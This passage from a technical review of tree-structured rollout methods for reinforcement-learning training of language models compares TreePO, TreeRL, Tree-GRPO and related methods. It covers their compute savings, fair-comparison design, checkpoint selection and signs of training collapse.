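Sharing only the prompt can also help a lot if the prompt is long. *PrefixFlow* reports that the prompt makes up 75.8 to 98.0 per cent of a typical sequence in tasks such as answering questions about documents, videos and charts. With eight outputs per prompt, processing the prompt once would reduce the number of tokens by a factor of three to seven. For a mathematics problem with a 200-token prompt and 4,000-token solutions, the reduction would be only 4 per cent.

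*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) claims that with $K$ responses, sharing the prompt reduces attention computation almost $K$-fold when the prompt is much longer than a response. That condition is too weak, because every response still attends to the whole prompt. With eight responses and a prompt eight times as long as each of them, the number of operations falls by a factor of about 3.2. The factor gets close to eight only when the prompt is much longer than all the responses combined.

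Sharing prompts saves memory too. *Prefix Grouper* (2025) used less GPU memory than standard GRPO at every group size it tested, from 2 to 16, with prompts of 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

All these methods aim to leave the gradients unchanged. Before relying on one, it's worth training on a small tree with and without it in 32-bit precision and checking that the gradients match to within rounding error.

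### TreePO's savings in sampling

*TreePO* saves time during generation. Its sampler generates all the outputs for a prompt one segment at a time. After each segment, it removes finished outputs, stops those that have started repeating, and forks some of the rest. Branches from the same fork reuse the cached text of the prefix they share. When some outputs stop early, their share of the branches goes to the outputs still running, which keeps the hardware busy. If the tree ends up with too few outputs, the sampler goes back to an earlier segment of a finished output and branches from there.

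In a speed test with 64 prompts and 64 outputs per prompt, tree sampling produced 40 per cent more outputs per second than ordinary sampling, on average across three models with 7 billion parameters. The paper's introduction describes this as 40 per cent less inference time, but the time per output fell by 29 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached about twice the speed of ordinary sampling as the number of outputs grew, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B was fastest at about 16 outputs per prompt, then slowed as its branches diverged and shared less text.

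A second test measured GPU hours and accuracy when sampling from models that had already finished training. These are the results for the best of them, where $b$ sets how widely the tree branches:

| Sampling | Majority-vote accuracy, % | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58.21 | 6.40 |
| Tree, $b=8$ | 58.06 | 5.05 |
| Tree, $b=4$ | 57.26 | 4.56 |
| Tree, $b=2$ | 54.67 | 3.65 |

Li and colleagues' table supports a saving of about 21 per cent in GPU hours at nearly the same accuracy, which is useful. On their conference poster, they claim the same accuracy at up to 43 per cent fewer GPU hours, but the row with the 43 per cent saving lost 3.5 points. Narrow trees probably do worse because more of their outputs share early text, so a mistake in that text affects many votes.

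Neither test measured the time needed to train a model to a given accuracy. *TreePO* notes that tree sampling made training more stable but slower to converge, which could offset some of the saving. Its training program also sampled outputs for 1,536 prompts at a time and kept 512 of the prompts, so at least two-thirds never reached the update. A full account of the computation has to include the sampling for those prompts.

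### Setting up a fair comparison

A comparison that matches only one cost leaves the others free to explain the result. Four runs are enough to separate the main explanations:

1. Independent outputs with GRPO, matched to the tree on generated tokens.
2. Independent outputs with GRPO, matched to the tree on the tokens processed in the update.
3. Tree outputs with ordinary GRPO credit.
4. Tree outputs with the tree method's own credit rule.

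For the small tree with repeated prefixes, the first run uses eight rollouts and the second uses 12. If ordinary GRPO credit on the tree beats the eight rollouts but not the 12, the tree is a way to get more training data with less compute, and the structure itself may add nothing. The gap between the two tree runs measures the effect of changing the credit rule. *TRACE* instead keeps the credit rule fixed and changes only where the sampler puts its branches.

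All four runs should use the same prompts, rewards and sampling settings. Each should have its own small learning-rate search, because different credit rules produce advantages of different sizes. The token counts should include discarded outputs, and for agents it makes sense to match the number of tool calls too.

Running each method more times makes smaller gains detectable. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, three runs per method give a standard error of 1.2 points on the difference, so a gain of 2 points could easily be chance. Five runs per method reduce the standard error to 0.95 points.

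The rule for choosing a checkpoint also affects the comparison. Cao and colleagues saved a checkpoint every five steps over 57 steps, tested all of them on the benchmarks, and reported the best one. They did this for every method, but the rule still favours methods whose scores fluctuate more. If 11 checkpoints had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would be about 1.6 points above the average, or 3.2 points if the standard deviation were 2. Real checkpoints resemble their neighbours, so the effect is smaller. The rule probably helped the baseline here, because all three GRPO runs that Cao and colleagues repeated with Qwen3-8B in non-reasoning mode collapsed late in training, and the best checkpoint's score doesn't reflect that collapse.

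A safer rule is to use the final checkpoint, or to choose one using separate validation problems. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) choose a checkpoint without using benchmark scores, by a rule that also handles collapse. They count a run as collapsed if its training reward, after reaching 98 per cent of its peak, stays below 80 per cent of the peak for five steps in a row. They test the last checkpoint saved before the collapse, or the final one if there was no collapse.

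### Warning signs during training

The most direct sign of a wasted tree is siblings that all get the same reward. The training program can log the share of forks where this happens, along with the share of equally large groups of initial chains where it happens. If the share is much higher for siblings, the forks probably come too late, when the answer is already settled. If both shares are close to 100%, the prompts are too easy or too hard, and moving the forks won't help. *CATPO* builds a check like this into training.

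Diversity can also fall over the whole run. Counting the distinct final answers per prompt shows this better than entropy alone, because high entropy isn't a goal in itself. When *TreePO* gave more branches to low-probability paths, entropy rose well above the other runs', outputs became longer, and accuracy was the lowest in that test.

When the size of the gradient spikes suddenly during training on trees, the first things to check are the largest advantage in the batch, which may come from a group with nearly identical rewards, and the prefix with the most copies.

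Wu and colleagues describe what happens before and during a collapse in training search agents. Entropy rises and then falls sharply, the tokens the model samples become less probable, and negative advantages outweigh positive ones for most of the run. The outputs become garbled and then turn into repeated words. The reward falls later than these signs appear, so it helps to set an alarm on entropy and regularly read a few outputs.

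### Tests by other research groups

Most results for tree methods come from the people who designed them. Two papers tested someone else's tree method as a baseline and reached different conclusions.

Cao and colleagues compared TreeRL with their own method, TreeAdv. The figures are average percentages over ten benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | TreeRL | TreeAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
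| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.64 | 31.00 | 20.64 | 31.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-reasoning mode | 29.54 | 46.24 | 29.88 | 49.37 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 49.85 | 48.73 | 50.13 | 51.54 |

TreeRL did far worse than GRPO on the two larger models, even though it used its default of 30 outputs per prompt to GRPO's 16. In non-reasoning mode, it barely changed the model. Its average output stayed at about 3,600 tokens, while GRPO's grew to 13,373.

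Different sampling settings may be part of the reason. Cao and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 70 per cent of the probability, whereas Hou and colleagues used 95 per cent and a higher temperature. TreeRL forks where the model chose an improbable token, so a stricter limit leaves fewer such places to fork and makes siblings more alike. Cao and colleagues also trained the instruction-tuned models at a fifteenth of the TreeRL paper's learning rate, although GRPO learned well at that rate. The test is therefore good evidence that TreeRL's default settings don't transfer to a new set-up, but weaker evidence against its credit rule.

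The GRPO results for Qwen3-8B in non-reasoning mode are also uncertain, because the paper reports identical scores on all ten benchmarks and identical output lengths for GRPO and DAPO, a modified version of GRPO. At least one of those rows is probably a copying mistake.

Tree-GRPO did better in outside hands. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B as a search agent with several methods, all using the same training data and search system. The scores measure word overlap with the reference answers, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over seven question-answering sets:

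| Method | Score | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.15 | Step 58 of 205 |
| Tree-GRPO | 52.47 | Step 147 of 205 |
| GRPO, with the opening reasoning marker in the prompt | 52.63 | Completed a full pass over the data |
| LLD | 54.70 | None |
| CalibAdv | 56.70 | None |

Tree-GRPO beat GRPO by 3.3 points, but it also trained for much longer before it collapsed. The scores come from checkpoints saved before the collapse, so Tree-GRPO's score reflects more useful training steps. The gap also varied by dataset, with Tree-GRPO 7.5 points ahead on HotpotQA but 1.8 points behind on 2Wiki, another set of multi-hop questions.

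A very small change to GRPO did just as well without a tree or extra sampling. The change moves the marker that begins every rollout's reasoning into the prompt. This takes the marker out of the loss, much like masking a prefix that the whole group shares. Otherwise, the marker gets positive advantages from some rollouts and negative ones from others.

The two best methods don't use trees either. LLD adds a penalty to stop training from making good outputs less likely. CalibAdv, which Wu and colleagues propose, reduces the penalty on a search in a failed rollout if the search found documents that successful rollouts also found. By a stricter version of this test, about 44 per cent of the penalised search steps were probably correct. Trees also address the problem of penalising correct steps, but here a signal from the retrieved documents worked better and took less compute. Such a signal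 is only available for tasks where the steps leave evidence that can be compared.

Both papers used the tree method as a rival to their own, so neither had much reason to tune it.

### Images and robots

The compute needed for each branch is more predictable in image diffusion than in text. TreeGRPO, a different method from Tree-GRPO, trains image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over a series of denoising steps. The shared prefix is a partly denoised image. When the number of steps is fixed, a branch that forks at the halfway point needs half the denoising steps of a new image, and no branch runs much longer than the others. Branches from the same fork differ only if the sampler adds fresh noise after it.

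TreeGRPO's rewards come from models that predict human preferences. A reward model must score each leaf, so every extra branch adds computation. A rising score is also weaker evidence of improvement than a correct answer, because training can push the model towards images that the reward model overrates. A fair comparison would include human judgements, or at least scores from a preference model not used in training.

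In a robot simulator like the one *Z-1* uses, forking from a saved state reduces both simulated movement and model output. This makes forking attractive when the physics takes longer to compute than the actions. A real robot's situation can't be copied this way, so someone would have to put the objects back and repeat the approach for every branch, and small differences between attempts would mean that the siblings no longer started from the same state.
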